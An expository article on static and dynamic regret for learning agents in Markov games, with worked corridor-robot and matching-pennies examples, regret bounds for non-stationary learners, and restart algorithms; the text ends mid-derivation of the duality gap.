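# Dynamic regret in Markov games with several learning agents

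## Markov games, regret and what a regret bound says

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents acting in a shared environment over a series of steps. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. At each step the environment is in some state, the agents choose their actions simultaneously, and their joint choice determines each agent's reward and the next state. Much of the theory of multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment, uses this model.

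Regret is the total reward a learner missed during learning, relative to some benchmark. Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight, while dynamic regret lets the benchmark change from one episode to the next. Researchers know fairly precisely how small regret can be for a learner alone in its environment. Several learners are harder to analyse because each agent's learning changes the problem the others face. The other learners can increase the constant in the regret bound, make the bound grow faster over time, or make a useful bound provably impossible.

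### The model

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define a finite-horizon Markov game with N agents, S states and episodes of H steps. Each agent has A actions in every state (if the agents differ, A is the largest number). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every step, state and joint action. A reward function gives each agent between 0 and 1 per step, so an agent's total reward in an episode is at most H. The agents play T episodes. Many papers write m or n for the number of agents and K for the number of episodes.

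Two delivery robots sharing a narrow corridor form a small Markov game. The corridor is either clear or jammed. Each robot can go, carrying a parcel through, or wait, sorting parcels at its own end for a smaller reward.

| State | Joint action | Robot 1 earns | Robot 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Both go | 0 | 0 | Jammed |
| Clear | Robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits | 1 | 0.4 | Clear |
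| Clear | Robot 1 waits, robot 2 goes | 0.4 | 1 | Clear |
| Clear | Both wait | 0.4 | 0.4 | Clear |
| Jammed | Both go | 0 | 0 | Jammed |
| Jammed | At least one waits | 0 | 0 | Clear |

An episode has two steps and starts with a clear corridor, so N, S, A and H all equal 2.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy assigns each action a probability that depends only on the current state and step number. A history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier in the episode. The value function of agent i under a joint policy π gives the agent's expected total reward from a given state and step until the end of the episode, and Vᵢ(π) denotes its value at the start. One computes the value function backwards from the last step, where it equals the expected reward. At each earlier step, it equals the expected reward for that step plus the expected value of the next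 state.

### The decision process that one agent faces

When the policies of all other agents are fixed for one episode, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) define this induced decision process explicitly in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*. Its reward for an action in a state is the agent's reward averaged over the other agents' actions under their policies, and its transition probabilities are averaged in the same way. The best policy in the induced process is the agent's best response to the others.

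Suppose robot 2 goes with probability q whenever the corridor is clear. If robot 1 goes, its average reward is 1 − q and the corridor jams with probability q. If it waits, its reward is 0.4 and the corridor never jams. If the corridor is already jammed at the last step, the reward is zero whatever the robots do, so only four deterministic Markov policies differ in value. Below, "wait–go" means waiting at step 1 and going at step 2 if the corridor is clear.

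| Robot 1's policy | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go–go | **1.44** | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Go–wait | 1.12 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Wait–go | 1.20 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| Wait–wait | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

In the top-left entry, going earns 0.8 on average at step 1, the corridor stays clear with probability 0.8, and going then earns another 0.8 on average, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.44. The best response is a different policy in each column, though the game is the same in all three.

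### Static regret

Let πᵗ be the joint policy in episode t, and let πᵗ₋ᵢ be the part of it that belongs to the agents other than i. The static regret of agent i, which many papers call external regret, is

Regᵢ(T) = max over π′ of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(π′, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ],

where the sum runs over the T episodes and π′ is one policy that agent i could have kept throughout.

Suppose robot 2 uses q = 0.2 in the first 5,000 episodes and q = 0.8 in the next 5,000. Averaging the outer columns of the table gives 0.84 for go–go, 0.70 for go–wait, 0.90 for wait–go and 0.80 for wait–wait. The benchmark is therefore wait–go, although it is not the best response in either half. A robot that played go–wait throughout has a regret of 0.20 per episode, or 2,000 in total. A robot that played go–go in the first half and wait–wait in the second averaged 1.12, so its regret is −2,200. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic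 Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) also notes that a learner that adapts can beat every fixed choice. A learner can therefore have low static regret and still fall far short of a benchmark that also adapts. Dynamic regret measures that shortfall.

The formula holds the other agents' policies fixed as they were actually played. It does not account for how robot 2 would have reacted if robot 1 had played wait–go from the start. Regret therefore does not predict what a different learner would have earned alongside the same agents.

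The value of the benchmark also depends on which policies π′ may range over. If robot 1 can see what robot 2 does, it can wait at step 1 and then go only if robot 2 waited too. This works because robot 2's first move is a clue to its current q. This single history-dependent policy averages 0.94 over the 10,000 episodes, more than any Markov policy. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows more generally that the best reply to a changing sequence of opponents' policies can need memory, even when each of those policies is Markov. That paper measures regret against history-dependent policies, while Erez and colleagues measure it against the smaller class of Markov policies. A bound proved against Markov policies does not carry over to history-dependent ones.

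### Feedback and the size of a bound

How small an agent can keep its regret depends on what it observes. With full-information feedback, the agent learns after each episode how well every alternative would have done. In a Markov game this usually means the exact expected return of each action in each state, given everyone's policies in that episode. With bandit feedback, it sees only the rewards along the path the episode took. If robot 1 goes and meets robot 2 in the middle, it receives a reward of 0 and learns nothing about waiting. The agent must therefore sometimes try actions that look inferior to find out how good they are.

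Exponential weights, a standard learning rule also called Hedge, shows how regret bounds of order √T arise. It picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's past payoff. Hartline (2026) analyses it in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* for k options with payoffs between 0 and h. With a learning rate ε, reacting to noise adds at most εhT to the regret, and learning slowly adds at most (h/ε) ln k. The two terms are equal at ε = √(ln k / T), which gives a regret of at most 2h√(T ln k), however the payoffs change from round to round. With bandit feedback, the learner can divide each observed payoff by the probability of choosing that option. The resulting estimates are correct on average but vary much more, and Hartline gives a bound of 2.63h√(Tk ln k) for a well-tuned version of the rule.

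For the corridor, let the options be the four policies in the table, so k = 4 and h = 2. The table below compares these two bounds with some simple growth rates.

| Bound on total regret | Total, T = 10,000 | Per episode | Total, T = 1,000,000 | Per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Corridor, full information | 471 | 0.047 | 4,710 | 0.0047 |
| Corridor, bandit | 1,239 | 0.124 | 12,390 | 0.0124 |
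| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 31,600 | 0.032 |
| 0.05 × T | 500 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 0.05 |

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. A bound of order √T is sublinear, since √T / T = 1/√T. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on total regret is 10 times larger and the bound on average loss is a tenth as large. With a T^(3/4) bound, the average also tends to zero, but 100 times as many episodes reduce it only by a factor of about 3. With linear regret, the average loss stays constant. The order of growth describes only the long run. For example, the linear bound in the last row is smaller than T^(3/4) until T reaches 160,000.

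In the simplest bandit problem, with one state and one step, no algorithm can improve on √(AT) in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Chen and colleagues also use a bound of order √(SAH³T), up to logarithmic factors, for a learner alone in an unknown but unchanging decision process. The step structure makes such a bound useful. Treating every Markov policy as a separate option, as in the corridor, gives k = A^(SH) options, which is 4^100, or about 10^60, for ten states, four actions and ten steps. The full-information bound is still usable, at roughly 235√T, because it depends only on the logarithm of k, although no computer could list the options. The bandit bound contains √k, about 10^30, and is useless. For the same sizes, √(SAH³T) is 200√T, again before logarithmic factors.

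A regret bound limits a sum, so it permits bad episodes as long as they are rare. For a lone learner in a fixed environment, Chen and colleagues turn it into a statement about a single policy by drawing one of the T policies at random. The expected gap between that policy and the optimum is the total regret divided by T. Since no gap can be negative, the policy's gap is at most 1/δ times that average with probability at least 1 − δ. If the average gap is 0.0124, for example, the policy is within 0.124 of the best with probability at least 0.9. The argument fails when other agents keep changing their policies. The gap to the best fixed policy can then be negative in some episodes, and a policy that did well in episode 500 may do badly against the opponents of episode 9,000.

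### Equilibrium as the absence of a gain from deviating alone

An equilibrium is a joint policy under which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Types of equilibrium differ in how agents may coordinate and in what a deviating agent may know.

In a Nash equilibrium the agents choose independently, and each one's policy is a best response to the others'. The corridor game has several. Robot 1 can always go while robot 2 always waits, which gives them rewards of 2 and 0.8. They can also take turns, one playing go–wait and the other wait–go, which gives each of them 1.4. In a symmetric equilibrium, both go with probability 3/7 at step 1 and, if the corridor is still clear, 3/5 at step 2. Each then gets 0.8 on average, the same as it would by always waiting. Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, even with two players and a single state. The problem is complete for the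 complexity class PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

A coarse correlated equilibrium does not require the robots to choose their policies independently. A dispatcher could draw a joint policy at random from a known distribution and tell each robot its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no robot gains, on average, by committing to its own policy in advance and ignoring the dispatcher. It is also a correlated equilibrium if no robot gains by replacing its recommendation after hearing it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

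Suppose the dispatcher has the robots take turns in 80% of episodes, with each robot going first in half of these, and tells both to play wait–wait in the remaining 20%. A robot that obeys earns 1.28 on average. The most it can earn by committing to a policy in advance is 1.04, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a robot told to play wait–wait knows that the other has the same instruction and would earn 2 instead of 0.8 by playing go–go.

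In a game with several steps, the timing of the recommendation also matters. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, describe a player who may stop at once for a payoff of 5/4, or continue to a stage where the mediator's coin toss gives it 2 or 1. Continuing is worth 3/2 on average, so a player who hears each recommendation only on reaching the relevant state will continue. A player who sees its whole recommended policy beforehand will stop whenever that policy leads to the payoff of 1. Correlated equilibrium therefore has weaker and stronger versions in Markov games.

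In a repeated game, which is a Markov game with one state and one step per episode, if every player has sublinear static regret, the time average of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If every agent's regret over T episodes is at most εT, a uniformly random draw from the T joint policies is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to a gain of ε. Foster and colleagues note that the converse also holds. If two corridor robots both have regret within the full-information bound, then after a million episodes neither could have gained more than 0.0047 per episode by committing to one of the four policies.

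The guarantee concerns only average play. Hartline describes two players of a rock-paper-scissors variant who keep responding to each other's last move and cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever, even though their average play is a correlated equilibrium. Small static regret also doesn't generally bring players near a Nash equilibrium, according to Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*. The exception is two-player zero-sum games, where the players' average strategies do approach one.

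### Why a fixed game looks non-stationary to each agent

Here, a decision process is stationary when its rewards and transition probabilities stay the same from one episode to the next. The corridor game is stationary because its rewards and its rule for jams never change, but robot 1 faces a new decision process each time robot 2 changes its policy. When q rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the average reward for going falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the risk of a jam rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and go–go drops from the best of the four policies to the worst. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) observe in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that the same action in the same state can give different results because the other agents have learned in the meantime. Robot 1's earlier experience is then evidence about a process that no longer exists. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017)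 gives the older name for this difficulty, the moving target problem.

If robot 2 stopped learning, robot 1 could treat it as part of the building and the difficulty would vanish. When both learn, each robot's changes cause the other to change. Suppose both begin with go–go, and each then plays the best response to the other's policy in the previous episode. In the first episode they jam and earn 0. The best response to go–go is wait–wait, so both wait in the next episode and earn 0.8. The best response to wait–wait is go–go, so they jam again. The robots keep alternating and average 0.4. Playing go–go in every episode against the same sequence of opponent policies would have averaged 1. Regret therefore grows by an average of 0.6 per episode and reaches 6,000 after 10,000 episodes, even though after the first episode each robot plays the policy that would have been optimal one episode earlier.

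The rule does badly partly because it is predictable. Hartline proves that any deterministic learner can suffer constant regret per round when the payoffs are chosen against it. Exponential weights randomises, and with full information its expected regret in the corridor stays below 471 over the same 10,000 episodes, whatever the other robot does.

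## Dynamic regret when only one agent learns

The theory of dynamic regret began with a single learner whose environment changes for external reasons. Its simplest setting is online convex optimisation, a repeated problem without states. In each of T rounds, the learner picks a point xₜ from a convex set, for example a probability distribution over the four corridor policies. It then observes a convex loss function fₜ and incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ). A reward is treated as a negative loss, and a round corresponds to an episode.

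### A benchmark that may move

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, compared the learner with an arbitrary sequence of points u₁, u₂, and so on, one for each round. The dynamic regret against that sequence is

Reg(u) = Σₜ [ fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(uₜ) ].

If all the uₜ are the same point, this is static regret. If each uₜ is the best point for its own round, it is what many papers call worst-case dynamic regret. In the corridor example where robot 2 switches from q = 0.2 to q = 0.8 after 5,000 episodes, a robot that always plays wait–go has zero static regret. Compared with playing go–go in the first half and wait–wait in the second, it loses 0.24 and then 0.20 per episode, or 2,200 in total.

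The best point of each round isn't always a sensible target. If the environment never changes but the losses are noisy, each round's minimiser moves with the noise, and a learner that follows it will overfit. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, therefore prefer a bound that holds for every benchmark sequence at once. Such a bound must depend on how much the benchmark moves, usually measured by its path length, P = Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖, which is zero for a fixed benchmark.

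### Gradient descent against a moving benchmark

Zinkevich's algorithm is online gradient descent. After each round the learner computes the gradient gₜ of the loss at xₜ and moves to xₜ − ηgₜ, where η is the step size. If that point is outside the convex set, the learner moves to the nearest point in the set. Let D be the largest distance between two points of the set and G the largest possible length of a gradient.

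The derivation starts from convexity, which gives fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(uₜ) ≤ gₜ · (xₜ − uₜ). It then tracks the learner's distance from the benchmark. Returning to the convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

‖xₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − uₜ‖² − 2η gₜ · (xₜ − uₜ) + η²G².

Rearranging bounds the loss of one round:

gₜ · (xₜ − uₜ) ≤ [ ‖xₜ − uₜ‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖² ] / 2η + ηG²/2.

Now sum over the rounds. With a fixed benchmark, each round's second distance cancels the next round's first, and at most D²/2η is left. With a moving benchmark, the cancellation leaves a remainder of ‖xₜ − uₜ‖² − ‖xₜ − uₜ₋₁‖² in each round. Both distances are at most D, so the remainder is at most 2D‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖. The total is

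Reg(u) ≤ D²/2η + DP/η + ηTG²/2.

Zhang and colleagues group the terms differently and have 7D²/4η as the first term, which changes only the constant. The middle term is the regret added by the moving benchmark. It multiplies P by 1/η because a learner with a small step size is slow to follow the benchmark.

A learner that ignores P can set η = D/(G√T), which gives a bound of G√T(D + P), of order √T(1 + P). A learner that knows P can choose the η that minimises the whole expression, which gives a bound of G√(T(D² + 2DP)), of order √(T(1 + P)). This reduces the dependence on P from linear to square-root.

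The learner doesn't know P, because the benchmark is chosen in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues' method, Ader, solves this by running several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and averaging their points using exponential weights. Some copy always has a step size within a factor of two of the best one, and the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of T. For T = 10,000, Ader uses eight. The table gives the three bounds for that T with D = G = 1. No learner can lose more than 10,000 here, so larger entries are uninformative.

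| Path length P of the benchmark | Step size ignores P | Step size tuned to P | Ader, P unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 365 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 458 | 840 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,418 | 2,273 |
| 1,000 | 100,100 | 4,473 | 6,876 |

More recent work reaches this rate by other methods and extends it. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) replaces the benchmark with a random sequence that changes rarely but equals the original benchmark on average, so any algorithm with a guarantee against benchmarks that switch only a few times also has a dynamic-regret bound. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) adds a fixed penalty for every change of action. Its upper bound is of order max{T^(2/3)P^(1/3), √T}, up to logarithmic factors, which is larger than the bound without the penalty when the benchmark drifts.

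### Why unlimited change means linear regret

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(T(1 + P)). They split the T rounds into about P/D blocks and let the benchmark move only between blocks, so its path length stays within P. In each block of length L, the learner faces a new static problem, where the worst-case regret is at least GD√L/2. Summing over the blocks gives at least (G/2)√(TDP). For P = 100 in the table, this lower bound is 500 and the upper bound is 1,418.

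If the benchmark may cross the whole set in every round, P is of order TD and the lower bound is of order T. For example, suppose there are two options and, after the learner chooses, a fair coin decides which pays 1 and which pays 0. Any learner averages 0.5 per round, while the best option in each round always pays 1, so the expected dynamic regret is T/2 even if the learner sees both payoffs afterwards. Static regret in the same game is of order √T, because even the best fixed option averages close to 0.5. Every sublinear bound on dynamic regret therefore assumes some limit on change.

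### Limiting the change in the losses

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the losses instead of the benchmark. Their variation budget V (without a subscript, to keep it apart from the value Vᵢ) is an upper limit on

Σₜ maxₓ | fₜ(x) − fₜ₋₁(x) |,

the largest change in any option's loss from one round to the next, added up over all rounds. They compare the learner with the best point of every round. In the corridor example, robot 2's one change lowers the value of go–go from 1.44 to 0.24 and moves the other three policies by less, so V = 1.2.

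Neither measure can replace the other. If the losses of all options rise and fall together, V is large but the best option never changes, so the path length of the best sequence is zero. The path length is large when two options are almost tied and the better one keeps changing, even though V can be tiny. For nonconvex losses, *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) uses the total change in the gradients. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at a minimum rate, this total also limits how far the minimisers move.

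A bound in terms of V rests on one inequality. Let x be the best point of round s and y the best point of round t, and let v be the total variation between the two rounds. Switching from fₜ to fₛ changes any loss by at most v, and x is at least as good as y in round s. Hence

fₜ(x) ≤ fₛ(x) + v ≤ fₛ(y) + v ≤ fₜ(y) + 2v.

If no point's loss has changed by more than v since a given point was best, that point is now at most 2v worse than the current best. A learner that sees each loss function exactly can therefore play the previous round's best point and have total regret of at most 2V after the first round, which is 2.4 in the corridor example. This rule fails for the two robots that alternate between jamming and waiting, because the value of go–go jumps between 0 and 2 every episode, so V grows linearly with T.

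With noisy or bandit feedback, the learner needs many rounds to find a good option, and by then its information may be out of date. Besbes and colleagues handle this by dividing the T rounds into batches of length B and restarting an ordinary static-regret learner at the start of each batch.

- Learning: a batch costs c√B against its best fixed point, for some constant c, and there are T/B batches. The total is cT/√B.
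- Staleness: the best fixed point of a batch is at most 2v worse per round than the best point of each round, where v is now the variation inside the batch. Over B rounds this is 2Bv, and over all batches at most 2BV.

The sum is cT/√B + 2BV. Longer batches reduce the regret from learning and increase the regret from staleness. Setting B = (T/V)^(2/3) makes the two terms the same order, and the sum becomes (c + 2)T^(2/3)V^(1/3).

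For the corridor with bandit feedback, Hartline's bound gives c = 12.39. With T = 10,000 and V = 1.2, the best batch length is about 870 episodes. Learning then contributes 4,190 to the regret bound and staleness contributes 2,100, for a total of about 6,300, or 0.63 per episode. With a million episodes and the same single change, the bound is 0.14 per episode. If the time of the change were known in advance, the robot could restart exactly once, and its bound over 10,000 episodes would be 12.39√(2 × 10,000), or about 1,750. The bound for a fixed schedule is higher because many of its restarts are unnecessary.

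The rate T^(2/3)V^(1/3) is nevertheless the best possible for general convex losses with noisy gradients. In the lower bound of Besbes and colleagues, the loss function is chosen at random from two almost identical functions at the start of each batch of B rounds. If the functions differ by about 1/√B, the noise hides the difference throughout the batch, and the learner's regret is about 1/√B per round. The changes use up (T/B) × 1/√B of the budget. Setting this equal to V gives B = (T/V)^(2/3) again, and a total regret of T/√B = T^(2/3)V^(1/3). A budget that grows linearly with T therefore forces linear regret. Strongly convex losses with noisy gradients allow the lower rate √(VT).

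The schedule depends on a guess at V, and a bad guess weakens the regret guarantee. If the learner assumes a constant budget but the true budget grows like T^(1/4), the guarantee is of order T^(11/12), whereas correct tuning would give T^(3/4).

### Decision processes that change between episodes

In a changing decision process, rewards and transition probabilities may differ from one episode to the next. The usual dynamic regret compares the learner's policy in each episode with the best policy for that episode's process. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the variation budget Δ as the sum, over episodes and steps, of the largest change in any average reward plus the largest change in any next-state distribution.

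RestartQ-UCB is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the future return of every action in every state without building a model of the transitions. It adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions so that the learner explores them, and it discards all its estimates at fixed intervals.

The restart argument carries over, with extra factors of H. A change in a reward alters the value of an action by the same amount. A change in the transitions can redirect the rest of the episode, so its effect on the value can be H times as large. If an interval between restarts uses up δ of the budget, the optimal values drift by at most Hδ within it. This error can enter at each of the H steps, so staleness costs up to order H²δ per episode, and H²ΔB over all intervals of B episodes. The learning cost per interval is of order √(SAH³B), as for a lone learner in a fixed process, and T/B intervals cost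 T√(SAH³/B). The two costs balance at B = (SA/H)^(1/3)(T/Δ)^(2/3), which gives

regret of order (SAΔ)^(1/3) H^(5/3) T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors and for large enough T. Mao and colleagues state their bound with T counting steps, which makes the power of H look smaller.

Mao and colleagues' lower bound is (SAΔ)^(1/3)H^(4/3)T^(2/3). It uses a process that switches to a new hard problem at regular intervals, so nothing the agent learned before remains useful. The upper bound is larger by a factor of H^(1/3), and they conjecture that a better construction could raise the lower bound. They also tested RestartQ-UCB on an exploration task with abrupt changes, where it collected 1.36 times the reward of the same algorithm without restarts, averaged over 30 runs.

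A learner can also forget old data gradually. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) gives data exponentially less weight as it ages, with a discount factor that falls as the variation budget grows.

Zhao, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes*, follow the path-length approach. They assume that transitions are fixed and known, losses may change arbitrarily, and the learner sees the whole loss function after each episode. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure, the probability of visiting each state and taking each action there. A policy's expected loss is linear in this measure, and the possible measures form a convex set, so the problem becomes one of online convex optimisation. As in Ader, the algorithm runs several learners with different step sizes in parallel. Against any sequence of benchmark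 policies with path length P, its regret is at most of order H√(T(ln M + P ln T)), where M is the number of state–action pairs. The path length here is the sum, over episodes and steps, of the largest change in the benchmark's action probabilities in any state.

They prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, in terms of the path length of the benchmark's occupancy measures. When the losses are predictable, a variant of the algorithm does better. If it uses the last episode's loss as a forecast, the sum of the squared changes in the loss from one episode to the next replaces the factor T in the bound. However, the bound assumes fixed transitions. In the corridor, robot 2's policy affects both robot 1's rewards and the risk of a jam, so the bound does not cover robot 1's problem.

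### When the learner does not know how much will change

RestartQ-UCB needs Δ in advance to choose its schedule. Mao and colleagues remove this requirement by letting a bandit algorithm try out different restart frequencies, at the price of an additional term of order H^(3/2)T^(3/4). Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, avoid the worse power of T. Their method, MASTER, wraps around an existing learning algorithm that performs well in a stable environment and keeps an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. It schedules copies of this algorithm with different durations at random and always follows the shortest copy active at the time. Two tests then look for change:

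- If a recently started copy earns clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far, some policy must have improved, and MASTER restarts.
- If the rewards have fallen well short of the optimistic estimates over the current block, conditions must have become worse, and MASTER also restarts.

For most settings, the resulting regret is of order min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T}, ignoring other parameters. L is the number of stable stretches, which is one more than the number of changes. Earlier methods with fixed restart periods or fixed memory lengths reached L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when the learner knew L.

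The next table compares the bounds for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, with a million episodes and one change of size Δ = 1, so L = 2. An agent can lose at most 10 per episode. The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how the formulas scale.

| Setting or method | Needs to know | Order of total regret | Per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone learner, fixed process | – | √(SAH³T) | 0.20 |
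| Lower bound, budget Δ | – | (SAΔ)^(1/3) H^(4/3) T^(2/3) | 0.74 |
| RestartQ-UCB | Δ | (SAΔ)^(1/3) H^(5/3) T^(2/3) | 1.59 |
| Mao and colleagues, Δ unknown | nothing | as above, plus H^(3/2) T^(3/4) | 2.59 |
| MASTER with Q-learning | nothing | smaller of √(SAH⁵LT) and (SAΔ)^(1/3) H^(7/3) T^(2/3) + √(SAH⁵T) | 2.83 |

For a single change, the √(LT) term eventually falls below the lower bound in the second row. This does not contradict the bound, which concerns the worst process with budget Δ, and that process changes many times.

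The omitted constants matter a great deal. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, prove that MASTER's tests cannot detect anything unless T is at least 1.24 billion. Below that, the method behaves like one that restarts at random. Its regret bound exceeds the trivial linear bound until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. In their bandit simulations, methods with dedicated statistical tests for sudden changes consistently did better than MASTER. The optimal rate in T is therefore a weak guide to choosing an algorithm. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports a significant gap between RestartQ-UCB's near-optimal bound and its performance in experiments.

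Not knowing the variation budget can also make higher regret unavoidable. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) finds the best possible regret in bandit problems, within a logarithmic factor, for every combination of noise budget and variation budget. When the rewards are noise-free, no single policy can achieve, for every variation budget, the rate possible when that budget is known. The loss is at least of order (T/A)^(1/4). Wei and Luo's result still holds because it concerns rates for noisy rewards, where the noise already slows learning.

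All of these guarantees give no useful bound if the environment keeps changing by a constant amount, since Δ is then proportional to T. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that under gradual change, sublinear regret requires the changes to shrink towards zero fast enough. Under abrupt change, the process need not converge, but the stable stretches must grow longer as T increases.

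## The benchmark when the other agents are learning too

The single-agent definition of dynamic regret compares a learner with the best policy for each episode's decision process. It carries over directly to several learners, because an agent whose fellow agents have fixed their policies for one episode faces an ordinary induced decision process. The dynamic regret of agent i is therefore

DRegᵢ(T) = Σₜ [ max over π′ of Vᵢ(π′, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ].

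Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, use this measure for repeated games. The formula differs from static regret only in that the maximum is inside the sum. No term can be negative, so a good episode cannot make up for a bad one. In the corridor game, suppose robot 1 plays go–wait throughout while robot 2 switches from q = 0.2 to q = 0.8 halfway through 10,000 episodes. Robot 1's best responses are worth 1.44 and then 0.80, or 1.12 on average, and it earns 0.70. Its dynamic regret is 4,200, and its static regret is 2,000.

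This benchmark is demanding because each agent must respond well to policies that the others are choosing at the same time. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, which can rank the same play very differently.

### Two Hedge players in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2's payoff is the opposite. In the only equilibrium, both show heads with probability 1/2, and each earns 0 on average.

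Let aₜ be player 1's probability of heads in round t minus its probability of tails, and let bₜ be the same difference for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is aₜbₜ. Playing heads would give it bₜ and playing tails −bₜ, so its best response earns |bₜ|. Player 2's expected payoff is −aₜbₜ, and its best response earns |aₜ|.

Both players use Hedge, the exponential-weights rule, with full information. They start by playing heads with probability 0.8 and use the step size η = 1/√T, which is 0.01 for T = 10,000. After each round, player 1 multiplies its odds of heads by exp(2ηbₜ), and player 2 multiplies its odds by exp(−2ηaₜ). After the first round, player 1's odds rise from 4 to 4.048, because heads had the higher payoff, and player 2's fall from 4 to 3.952. The table gives approximate values for the first half of a circuit.

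| Round | Player 1, heads | Player 2, heads | Player 1's payoff | Player 1 could gain | Player 2 could gain | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 195 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.36 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| 292 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |

Heads and tails swap roles in the other half of the circuit, and both players are back near 0.8 at about round 780. They circle the equilibrium about 12 times in 10,000 rounds. Each circuit is slightly wider than the last, and player 1's highest probability of heads rises from 0.88 to 0.94.

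A short argument shows that they never get closer to the equilibrium. Let u and v be half the logarithm of each player's odds of heads, so that a = tanh u and b = tanh v. In each round u changes by ηb and v by −ηa. Consider the quantity

L = ln cosh u + ln cosh v,

which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The function ln cosh is convex and its slope is tanh. The first term therefore rises by at least ηab and the second by at least −ηab, so L never falls. Since L also equals −½ ln[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)], the product (1 − a²)(1 − b²) never exceeds its starting value of 0.64², or 0.4096. The product is at least 1 − (|a| + |b|)², which gives |a| + |b| ≥ √0.5904 = 0.768 in every round.

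That sum equals the total the two players could have gained by best responding, because the payoffs ab and −ab cancel. Their dynamic regrets therefore add up to at least 0.768T. Averaged over the circuits, each player's dynamic regret is about 0.58 per round.

Hedge's static regret stays small here, at most 2.11√T. For payoffs between −1 and 1, it is at most ln(1/w)/η + ηT/2, where w is the starting probability of the best action, which is at least 0.2 in this case.

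| Total over all rounds | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on each player's static regret | 211 | 2,110 |
| Each player's dynamic regret, approximately | 5,800 | 580,000 |
| Lower bound on the sum of both dynamic regrets | 7,680 | 768,000 |

In the shorter run, the players' static regrets are about 31 and 110. Their average probabilities of showing heads over all rounds are 0.504 and 0.503, so their average play is almost exactly the equilibrium, even though their actual play never approaches it. If the step size does not shrink as T grows, play keeps drifting away from the equilibrium. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) proved that the players end up playing pure strategies in a version with sampled actions.

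The linear dynamic regret comes from the learning rule. Anagnostides and colleagues show that in any fixed two-player zero-sum game, each player has dynamic regret of order √T if both use certain optimistic rules, which treat the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's.

### The duality gap and the value of the game

The cancellation in matching pennies works in every two-player zero-sum Markov game. Let V(μ, ν) be player 1's expected total reward when player 1 uses μ and player 2 uses ν, so that player 2 receives −V(μ, ν). Then

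DReg₁ + DReg₂ = Σₜ [ max over μ′ of V(μ′, νᵗ) − V(μᵗ, νᵗ) ] + Σₜ [ V(μᵗ, νᵗ) − min over ν′ of V(μᵗ, ν′) ]

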